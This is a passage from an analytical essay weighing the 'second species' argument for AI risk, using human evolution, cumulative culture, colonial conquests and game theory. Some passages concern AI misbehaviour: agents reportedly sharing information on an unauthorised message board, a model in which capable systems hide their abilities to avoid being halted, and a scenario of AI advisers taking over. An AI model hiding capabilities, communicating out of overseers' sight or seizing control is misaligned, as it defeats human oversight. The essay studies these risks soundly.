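| Historical accident | 33% | 95% | About 50% | About 9% |

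The animal evidence nearly eliminates the ranking rule and leaves the threshold rule and the accident view equally likely. In the last column, human dominance favours the threshold rule by 10 to 1, because it is certain under that rule and has a one in ten chance under the accident view. This ratio assumes that humans were picked before anyone knew they would dominate. People chose humans because they dominate, so the true ratio is much closer to 1, and the second-to-last column is the better guide.

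A more extreme accident view holds that intelligence had nothing to do with human dominance. On this view, it is a remarkable coincidence that the one species in control is also the most intelligent. Part of that coincidence comes from defining control as deliberate, but the view is still hard to believe. The version in the table avoids this problem by treating intelligence as necessary.

The fact that dominance arose only once may not support the accident view, though biologists have often taken a trait's single origin as evidence that it arose by accident. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life must be very unlikely, because humans took so much of the Sun's lifetime to appear. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that humans may have come late because Earth was not suitable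 for them any earlier. They also give two reasons why something might appear to have happened only once.

The record of past cases may be incomplete. Plants and algae gained the ability to photosynthesise when a distant ancestor took in a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same around 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if it had died out long ago, biologists would probably never have known about it.

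The other reason is that the first species to gain control may stop others from doing the same. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that humans then "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the way of life that the others depended on. If so, humans would be the only dominant species even if intelligence above some threshold reliably led to control. Both the threshold rule and the accident view can therefore explain why only one species dominates, so that fact gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

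### A gap above human level

Proponents also need the claim that a large enough advantage over humans would bring control over them. In every pair of living species, at least one is below human level. Chimpanzees' failure to control leopards and humans' control of gorillas are each equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and looking at animals should not change the probability anyone gives the claim. Someone who started at 20 percent should stay at 20 percent.

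The human case can still provide indirect evidence to someone who already believes that the two levels are connected. Brewer and colleagues give a similar example from astronomy. The fact that humans live near a yellow star gives no direct information about when life appears near small red stars, but it gives some indirect information to anyone who already thinks that life develops in similar ways around both kinds of star.

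Suppose someone puts the chance that a further threshold lies above humans at 40 percent if the threshold rule is true and 20 percent if human dominance was an accident. If they consider the two explanations equally likely, the overall chance is 30 percent. Ignoring the selection effect and counting the human case in full, at 10 to 1 for the threshold rule, would raise it to about 38 percent. That is a change of only eight points, and the 20 and 40 percent figures were themselves guesses about machines. Someone who expected AI to take control because they believed the ranking rule has more to revise, since the animal evidence removes most of their reason for expecting it.

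### When one case is enough

Proponents can answer much of this by pointing out that people are often right to generalise from one case. A chemist who sees a pinch of a new salt dissolve in water expects the rest of the jar to dissolve too. In July 1945 American physicists tested a single plutonium bomb in New Mexico. It worked, and so did the next one of the same design, less than a month later. They trusted the simpler uranium bomb so much that they did not test it before the attack on Hiroshima.

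The chemist and the physicists could do this because they understood the mechanism. Samples of a pure substance behave alike, and bombs built to the same plan contain the same parts, so a design will work either nearly every time or almost never. Suppose engineers think a new device is equally likely to be sound and work 95 percent of the time, or to be flawed and work 5 percent of the time. After one successful test, the probability that it is sound rises from 50 to 95 percent, and the chance that the next test succeeds is about 90 percent. Laplace's formula would give 67 percent, because he treated every success rate as equally likely.

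Laplace knew that his formula was no substitute for understanding what causes an event. He used it to calculate the odds that the Sun would rise the next day, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and got about 1.8 million to one. But he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

To draw a strong conclusion about AI from the human case, a proponent would have to show what made humans dominant and that AI would have it too. Scholars still disagree about whether the cause was individual intelligence or accumulated culture. A successful test is also good evidence only about devices built in the same way as the one tested, and machines differ from humans in their bodies, origins and, perhaps, goals. Spiegel and Turner were in a similar position, and their prior had so much influence on the result because they had no good theory of how life begins.

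If a proponent can describe the mechanism, the argument depends mostly on that description. Human history then confirms that such a mechanism can work in at least one species, and the failure of other apes to gain control no longer matters, provided they lacked one of the necessary parts. Brock asks for such a description.

One case is also enough for an existence proof. Shulman and Bostrom quote the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who noted that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. Selection effects can't weaken such a proof, because even if intelligence like ours evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, it can still evolve. Human dominance proves that one species can control the fate of many others, but it doesn't prove that anything could do the same to humans.

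Carlsmith and Ngo use the comparison only for this, so the objection doesn't affect their positions. It does defeat Hinton's appeal to a track record, because that record contains only one case, humans, and people chose it because humans had become dominant.

The objection also gives no reason to think AI is safer. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence appear, so there are no trials that exactly match the question. For zero successes in zero trials, Laplace's formula gives a probability of one half, with an interval from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. One half would be a poor estimate of the danger because it ignores everything people know about AI, but someone with no relevant cases to count has no more reason to start near zero than near 100 percent.

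## Whether intelligence or accumulated culture made humans dominant

We could infer more about AI from the human case if we knew what made humans dominant. Proponents of the second species argument usually credit humans' greater cognitive abilities. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that humans may dominate because they can communicate and store information in culture and artefacts, regardless of individual ability. A lone, unarmed human would pose little threat to a gorilla, but people clear gorillas' forests with chainsaws, which no one person could have invented from scratch.

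Both explanations involve the brain. If intelligence made humans dominant, their power comes mainly from reasoning their way to better tools and plans. If accumulated culture did, humans are mainly better than other species at learning from one another, and their power comes from what many generations have learned.

### The timing problem

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago. Humans have therefore farmed for about 4 percent of those 300,000 years and had industry for less than 0.1 percent.

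Human brains have stayed about the same size since the time of the people whose fossils were found in Morocco, though those people had longer, lower skulls. The rounder modern shape was common by about 35,000 years ago, so some change in the brain may have mattered, but that change ended long before farming began. The ancestors of some groups in southern Africa separated from everyone else's well over 100,000 years ago, yet children from every human population can learn to read or to write software. The ability to learn these skills therefore probably existed before anyone had a use for it.

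A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years and then gained power through cultural evolution. Chapman exaggerates the weakness of early humans, who crossed open sea to Australia around 50,000 years ago and probably wiped out most of its large animals. His argument is stronger for the industrial revolution, which happened much too fast for changes in inborn intelligence to explain it. Control in the strict sense also came late, since nobody could deliberately eradicate a species until people had vaccines, records and international organisations.

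Simple tools do not prove that early people had simple minds. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* notes that the tools of present-day hunter-gatherers differ because of practical factors, such as diet, available materials and how often they move, not differences in cognitive capacity. The same may have been true 200,000 years ago.

The timing problem therefore shows that inborn intelligence was not enough to make humans dominant, but it may still have been necessary, with some later change acting as the trigger. That trigger may have been the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, since people in several parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years of it.

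### How culture accumulates

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is the best-known defender of the cultural explanation. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after eating nardoo, a fern that is poisonous without careful preparation. The local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare it, and they kept alive John King, the only survivor at the camp. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but had not inherited their knowledge.

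Such knowledge is an example of cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. For example, a young hunter copies the bow of the best hunter he knows. His copy will usually be a bit worse, but occasionally a hunter makes a better one, by luck or by experiment. The next generation then copies the improved bow and starts from there. Faithful copying alone can't produce this progress. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture* explains, people must also prefer the better versions, for instance by copying whoever seems most successful.

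The number of people who learn from one another matters too. A large group has more inventors, and it is less likely to lose a technique because the one person who knew it died, as *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put this into a formula. If everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, then

*change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)*

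Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β measures how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people learning from one another. The natural logarithm, ln, grows more slowly as *N* rises.

Suppose a skill is hard to copy, with α at 7.5 and β at 1. In a group of 4,000 learners, average skill rises by about 1.4 each generation. In a group of 800, it falls by about 0.2, because the best of 800 copies isn't good enough to make up for the usual losses. The break-even point is about 1,000 people. For an easier skill, with α at 5, the group of 800 also improves. A community that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours could therefore forget its most difficult techniques while getting better at simple ones, without any change in its members' brains.

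Henrich also thinks culture changed human genes. Cooking and pounding food makes it easier to digest, so people who had learned to do this could manage with smaller guts and spend more energy on their brains. Larger brains made them better learners, which let them acquire more culture, which in turn favoured still better learners. If he is right, human intelligence is partly a product of culture as well as a cause of it.

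### Tasmania

Henrich developed his formula to explain what happened in Tasmania, an island south of Australia. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

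The Tasmanians seem to have once had more technology. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools slightly improved, which fits the prediction about simpler skills. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so he attributes the losses to isolation. He estimates that only about 800 Tasmanians were learning any given skill from one another.

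Other researchers have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and sewn clothing because these weren't worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich counters that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the even colder southern tip of South America, fished, wore sewn capes and made bone-tipped arrows in a fourteen-step process. They had also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject the whole account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built seaworthy canoes, which are harder to make. They also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other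 explanation for complex tools. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues add that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents and don't all seek out the best practitioner.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, objects that most of these studies used census figures, which can understate how many people someone learns from. A band of 50 people that regularly meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands. The reply also defends the formula against the point about parents. If people copy the most skilled person only one time in ten, for example, skill changes a tenth as fast but the break-even population stays the same. The criticism would succeed only if people never improved on what their parents taught them, and there is good evidence that people do improve on it. Aka foragers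 in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents.

Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian finds for a separate paper, and the critics have the better case on them. If the only certain loss is a sharpened bone, Tasmania is poor evidence that isolation destroys difficult skills. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, an earlier contribution to the dispute, goes further, saying the model contradicts what we know about hunter-gatherers in general.

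The idea that connected groups preserve more knowledge has better support from the laboratory. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people learn to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned and improved on it more often. The players had only a short time together, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a real society forgets, but it does show that group size can affect how much people retain and improve even when their intelligence is similar.

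### Apes and children

If humans are simply more intelligent than apes, young children should beat apes at every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the same set of tasks. Some were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

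| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, and much worse with the stick. But they were much better at learning from other people. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special social skills for learning what their group knows, and that adults' other abilities come largely from using those skills as children.

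This is strong evidence about two-year-olds but weaker evidence about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains were still growing. Human adults would do far better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and the experiment can't separate the effect of culture from the effect of a brain that takes longer to mature. Herrmann and colleagues also mention another possible interpretation, that humans are distinguished by a general ability to understand hidden causes, including the thoughts and intentions behind what others do. This would fit the children's better performance on the three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting.

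Social skill alone can't explain human dominance either. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and dogs have not built up technology.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues later tested accumulation more directly in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, using a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and children aged three and four got increasingly attractive stickers.

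One of 33 chimpanzees reached the final stage after each group had the box for 30 hours. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. Fifteen of 35 children reached it, with two and a half hours per group. The children told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied each other's actions and gave away 215 of their stickers. Children who received more help got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins never gave another animal food they had won. Chimpanzees hardly improved even when the researchers put a trained demonstrator in the group.

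Dean and colleagues concluded that the children succeeded because of teaching, imitation and generosity, but they had not tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine solved all three stages without help. More of the children in groups got started (27, against 16 of those tested alone), but the difference in how many finished could easily have been due to chance.

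Reindl and colleagues present this as a problem of definition. The box still tests cumulative culture if the term means any process in which shared learning leads to gradual improvement, but not if the end result must be something no individual could achieve alone. Their result also supports the view that individual intelligence matters. A quarter of the children, working alone, did in 20 minutes what only one chimpanzee in 33 managed in 30 hours with plenty of company. But these children had grown up with doors, buttons and dials, so even those working alone were drawing on culture.

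### Chimpanzees and bumblebees since 2024

Two experiments published in March 2024 cast doubt on the idea, once held by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others a skill they couldn't work out for themselves.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned the skill after watching. It was still hard for them. One chimpanzee, Maggie, watched 289 successful attempts and never learned.

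Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push a blue tab aside before a red one would move and uncover sugar water. Bees in three colonies failed to open it in 12 or 24 days of trying. Training a bee to open it took about two days, and the researchers had to reward the first step temporarily. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box by foraging beside a trained one, without any reward for the first step.

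In both experiments, however, humans invented the skill, and no chimpanzee or bee improved on it. Bumblebees also have little chance to build up traditions, because the whole colony except its young queens dies at the end of the season. The experiments suggest that the ability to learn what one couldn't invent is fairly common and doesn't need a large brain. Humans, unlike these animals, repeat the process thousands of times, with each invention building on earlier ones.

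Wild chimpanzees may also accumulate a little culture. In November 2024 Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and colleagues compared chimpanzee populations across Africa and found that those using several tools in sequence tended to have closer genetic links with other populations. Females usually move to a new group when they mature, and they may carry techniques with them. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if contact between groups helps chimpanzee culture accumulate, as Henrich thinks it does for humans.

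### Whether culture depends on intelligence

Defenders of the intelligence explanation can accept all this and ask why humans have so much more culture than chimpanzees. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that humans evolved to survive by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating, using language to share what they learned. On this view, people accumulate culture because they are intelligent enough to invent things worth copying and to understand what they copy.

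A human brain achieves little without culture, and the best evidence that culture also achieves little without a human brain comes from apes that grew up with people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to speak, and the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months. Neither Gua nor Kanzi, the ape in Bostrom's talk, acquired most of the culture around them, whereas a human child would have.

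One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that humans and chimpanzees have virtually the same individual intelligence and differ purely in imitation. That can't be right if intelligence includes the ability to learn from others, as it does in Carlsmith's definition and most others, so part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Under a broad definition, intelligence is still a cause of human dominance, and Henrich's evidence shows which parts of it mattered most.

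The substantive disagreement is about where inventions come from. Henrich writes that much of the progress in technology and skills came from people selectively copying "lucky errors and occasional experiments". That is plausible for arrows and medicinal plants, since people can use a technique for centuries without knowing why it works. It is less plausible for the atomic bomb, which physicists designed from theory before anyone had seen one explode. But those physicists had spent years learning mathematics and physics that others had worked out, and thousands of engineers turned their calculations into a weapon.

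The premise that humans dominate because they are individually more intelligent is therefore at best half true, and an argument that goes directly from greater intelligence to control leaves out most of what happened. People needed unusual brains to start accumulating culture. Almost all the growth in their power came after that, while their brains stayed much the same, so the gap between humans and gorillas today reflects culture far more than any recent change in intelligence.

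### What each explanation implies for AI

If individual intelligence made humans dominant, the main danger would be a single sufficiently clever AI system. If accumulated culture did, many systems that share what they learn and build on it would be more worrying than one clever system. "More intelligent than a human" would also be a poor measure of danger, because an AI that outperformed any one person would still face the combined knowledge and institutions of billions. Another commenter on the same thread complains that people confuse being as intelligent as a modern educated person with being as intelligent as humanity, or as a randomly chosen *Homo sapiens* from history.

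This is only partly reassuring, because an AI model, unlike a castaway, begins with a large part of what humans have accumulated. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing and code. One commenter calls this a "culture overhang" and suggests that a developer in 1950 with today's computers and methods, but no internet to train on, might not have got a model to do very much.

AI systems can also pass on what they learn by leaving notes or software for other systems to use. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, which they can't do with a person. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes both α and β zero, so it causes no loss but also no improvement. Any improvement must come from the copies working on different problems, trying different approaches or reasoning out something new.

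Each additional learner helps less than the last, because the formula depends on the logarithm of *N*. Going from a thousand learners to a million adds as much as going from a million to a billion. A million copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, and would then contribute far less than a million different learners. However, the formula describes human skills and assumes that improvements are mostly luck. Systems that could reliably reason their way to better methods would not be limited by it.

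AI can also lose accumulated culture. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The rarer features of the original human text disappeared first, and after several generations the output became nonsense. Other researchers have found that developers can largely avoid this by adding the new text to the human text instead of replacing it. Selecting good outputs and discarding bad ones also helps, as it does when people make bows.

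AI systems already build on earlier work when a computer can score the results. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs. It tests each new program, stores the best ones and gives them to the models as starting points. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying a method from 1969 twice requires. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models it uses. This resembles Henrich's feedback between culture and brains, though engineers, not natural selection, put the improvement to use.

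In the same month, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves) rewrite their own software. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents, any of which can become the parent of a new version. Over 80 rounds, its score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. It did worse when the researchers removed the archive and built only on the latest version. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better accumulated tools, much as human power grew without larger brains.

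In both systems, people chose the goal and wrote the test. But agents don't always need people to arrange the sharing. The independent evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating exchanged information on a message board nobody had authorised. Accumulation should be fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a result in seconds or hours. In medicine or politics, it may take years to learn which of two ideas was better, and faster thinking shortens only part of that wait.

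### A difference in degree or in kind

People who accept the cultural explanation disagree about whether AI would be only a faster version of what humans already do. gjm leans towards a difference of degree, but one of his readers thinks AI would differ in kind because it would be potentially immortal and able to make copies of itself that share the same goals and update one another's memories. A person who learns surgery can't give the skill to a thousand colleagues overnight, and people who cooperate usually have to deal with conflicting interests.

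Whether such abilities amount to a difference in kind depends partly on whether humans can still learn from what AI systems discover. A chimpanzee can't read a chemistry textbook however long it has, but people can study a computer's proof or use a drug that an AI system designed, so AI discoveries can become part of human culture and add to human power. If AI systems accumulated methods that people could not follow even with patient teaching, or could not check before they had to act, people would be in something like the chimpanzee's position, even if no single machine had crossed a threshold of intelligence.

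A difference in the degree of accumulated culture may be enough to endanger the group with less. When British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803, they and the Aboriginal Tasmanians had the same kind of brains, and both had language and cumulative culture. But the colonists belonged to a far larger network of people who had been learning from one another, and they had guns, ships and a steady supply of new settlers. Within about thirty years, violence, disease and forced removal had emptied the main island of nearly all its Aboriginal people, though their descendants live there today.

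## Whether a more capable party always takes control

A group can lose control of its future to people no more intelligent than itself, as happened in Tasmania. The second species argument depends on a different claim, that a party facing a more capable one ends up losing control to it. This is false of many pairs of animals, but it might hold among parties that are all at least as intelligent as humans. Human history offers a rough test, because conquerors, ministers, managers and states have often gained power over people with less knowledge, weaker weapons or poorer organisation.

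### Three ways of losing control

"Surrender" is an odd word for what happened to gorillas, which never had any control over humans to give up. A party can lose control in at least three ways:

- Another party overpowers it, by force or by taking what it needs.
- It delegates decisions to another party but can still take them back.
- It delegates so much that it can no longer take the decisions back.

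People are now giving power to AI systems by delegation. Humans overpowered gorillas, which never delegated any power to them, so the gorilla case provides no evidence about delegation. A bank that lets a program approve loans can go back to human staff the next month. But if it dismisses the staff and takes on more customers than people could handle, going back may become too expensive to consider.

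People can delegate a decision without losing anything important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A driver who follows a navigation app no longer chooses the route but still chooses the destination. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if AI disrupted the food supply.

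Delegation can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. A safety check before launch might miss this if it finds that no single answer could do much harm. The paper concludes that the dangerous capability "is not intelligence; it is persistence." That goes too far, since people are more likely to stop checking an adviser that is usually right, but the argument explains how a fairly modest system could come to make someone's decisions.

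### How AI differs from a rival species

Humans facing AI are in a different position from gorillas facing humans. Some of the differences help humans and others help AI.

| Difference | Whom it helps | Comparison with gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| People design, train and select AI systems | Humans | Gorillas had no say in how humans evolved |
| People can refuse to deploy an AI system | Humans | Gorillas could not keep humans from spreading |
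| AI systems need chips and electricity that people supply | Humans, for now | Early humans needed almost nothing from gorillas |
| Developers can copy an AI system in minutes | Mostly AI | Human numbers grew slowly, over many generations |
| AI systems can work much faster than people | AI | Humans took hundreds of thousands of years to become dominant |
| People give AI systems access to banks, offices and computer networks | AI | Gorillas had no institutions for humans to enter |

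Humans' advantages are large, but they help only if people use them. Refusing to deploy a dangerous system, for example, requires knowing which systems are dangerous. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to show how people could fail to identify them. If people would halt any highly capable system they found, such a system has a reason to appear less capable than it is, at least when hiding its abilities takes little effort and is hard to detect. Even a system that means well may hide its abilities if it values continuing to run. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt a system on capability alone.

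People choose which AI systems to keep, but systems that gain more resources may also spread faster, so selection can favour systems that leave less for people. In Mohseni's model, a system that keeps everything for itself spreads unless its expected penalty is at least as large as the share that well-behaved systems leave to people. Suppose that share is 20 percent of the resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30 percent of the resources of each one they catch, the expected penalty is only 15 percent, so the selfish systems spread.

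Another difference is that evolution gave humans their drive to survive, whereas developers try to choose what an AI system will pursue. This matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, a loss of control requires both dangerous capabilities and a tendency to use them against human intentions. Humans benefit if developers succeed, but not if they fail or if someone deliberately builds a system to undermine human control, which the report also considers possible.

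### Conquest by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI system could take over the world without first being stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese, had seized ports around much of the Indian Ocean by 1513.

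Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better technology and strategy than their opponents, but not much better. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that European guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He attributes the Europeans' skill at diplomacy mainly to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while the Incas had never dealt with anyone like the Spanish. If so, the Europeans' decisive advantage was accumulated knowledge rather than intelligence.

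The size of these forces is also misleading, because Cortés took Tenochtitlan with far more than 500 men. By the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, on Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the invasion would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land, food and a safe place to retreat to.

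The Tlaxcaltecs had reason to think an alliance with Spain was a good bargain, because a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed the others and left them to run their own affairs. They did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed, and once they had helped Spain defeat the Aztecs, they could not reverse the result. Kokotajlo imagines a similar outcome with AI, where people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

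Some of Kokotajlo's readers objected that smallpox, which Europeans brought to the Americas, was mainly responsible for the conquests there. He replies that it reached central Mexico only after Cortés had entered the capital, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Historians disagree about how severe the Mexican epidemic was. Francis Brooks called it mild, but McCaa (1995) argues against him in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, using accounts in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Disease and disorder helped Pizarro more, since he arrived during an epidemic and a civil war.

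These cases have the same selection problem as the human case, because Kokotajlo started with famous conquerors. To his credit, he predicted that a third example existed before he looked for one and found Afonso. But the three conquerors are not independent examples, since they all came from neighbouring countries within a few decades and Pizarro copied Cortés. When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions to the Americas had found little and starved.

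Some Europeans also failed against people who fought back. Afonso attacked the port of Aden in 1513 but could not take it. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, adopted horses and kept most of their territory until the nineteenth century. They had no emperor or capital for the Spanish to capture. A small force with a modest advantage can therefore conquer a much larger society, especially a divided one, but the same advantage may achieve little against one organised differently.

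### Ministers, managers and states

In the seventh century, the kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, left more and more of the government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace. Several of the kings were children. The mayors led armies and rewarded their supporters with land, so powerful families came to depend on them instead of the king. In 751 one of the mayors, Pepin, deposed the last of these kings with the pope's support and took the throne.

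Japanese emperors lost most of their power to military rulers, the shoguns, in the late twelfth century. Within a few decades the shogun was a figurehead too, and a family of regents governed in his name. Emperors kept their title under several lines of shoguns. In the 1860s, rival lords rebelled in the emperor's name and overthrew the last shogun. Even so, the men who had led the rebellion mostly ran the new government.

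Capable ministers don't always prevail over their rulers, though. Otto von Bismarck had unified Germany and was probably the most skilful statesman in Europe when Wilhelm II, who was 31, forced him out in 1890. The constitution let the emperor dismiss his chancellor, and the army and the civil service obeyed the emperor. By contrast, the king Pepin deposed had no one left to obey him. In both cases, the outcome depended on whose orders other people would follow, and ability mattered mainly as a way of gaining their loyalty.

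Company law is meant to keep owners in a position like Wilhelm's. Managers usually know far more about a business than its shareholders do, but shareholders can replace the board, the board can dismiss the managers, and a rival can buy a badly run firm. These rights are less effective when the company can't do without the person in charge. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

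States and companies can be seen as more capable than any single person because they combine the work of many. Freitas-Groff uses them as another reference class, asking what share of resources they control. His figures range from 9 percent, the share of the world's assets that governments own, to 99.9 percent. Corporate assets are 54 or 63 percent of the total, depending on the measure, and American government spending is 44 percent of the economy. His weighted average is 40 percent.

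That is several times the average he gets from animal species, but it is harder to interpret. The 99.9 percent is the share of people who are citizens of some country, and being a citizen of Norway does not make someone a resource that Norway controls. This figure also raises his geometric mean to 59 percent. Without it, the mean would be about 34 percent if the other figures counted equally.

According to Freitas-Groff, the main problem is that states and companies consist of people, so it is hard to say which resources belong to the institution and which to individuals. Citizens pay taxes and get schools and roads in return, and they can vote out the government or move abroad. Governments also compete with one another for workers and investment. A state is far stronger than any of its citizens, but they have some power over it because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve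 in its army.

### Why unequal parties often coexist

Many unequal parties have lived side by side for centuries, so a superintelligence might also leave humans alone or cooperate with them. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In their model, later called the hawk-dove game, two animals want the same piece of food. A hawk fights for it, while a dove shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk.

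Suppose getting the food adds 4 points and losing a fight subtracts 10. The table shows the average score for the animal choosing the row.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Two equally strong hawks each win half the time, so on average each gets half of 4 minus half of 10, which is −3. Hawks do better than doves when most others are doves, but not when most others are hawks. The two strategies do equally well when 40 percent of the animals are hawks, and natural selection pushes the population towards that mix. Peace is common even though none of the animals are kind, because fights are so harmful.

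The result changes if one side is much stronger. If it wins 95 percent of its fights, it averages 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10, or 3.3 points, by fighting, which is more than the 2 it would get by sharing. The weaker side would lose more than 9 points on average by fighting, so it does better to give way and get nothing. The stronger side would do better by sharing only if it lost more than 36 points when defeated. The hawk-dove game therefore gives humans reason for confidence only if they can still hurt a superintelligence badly.

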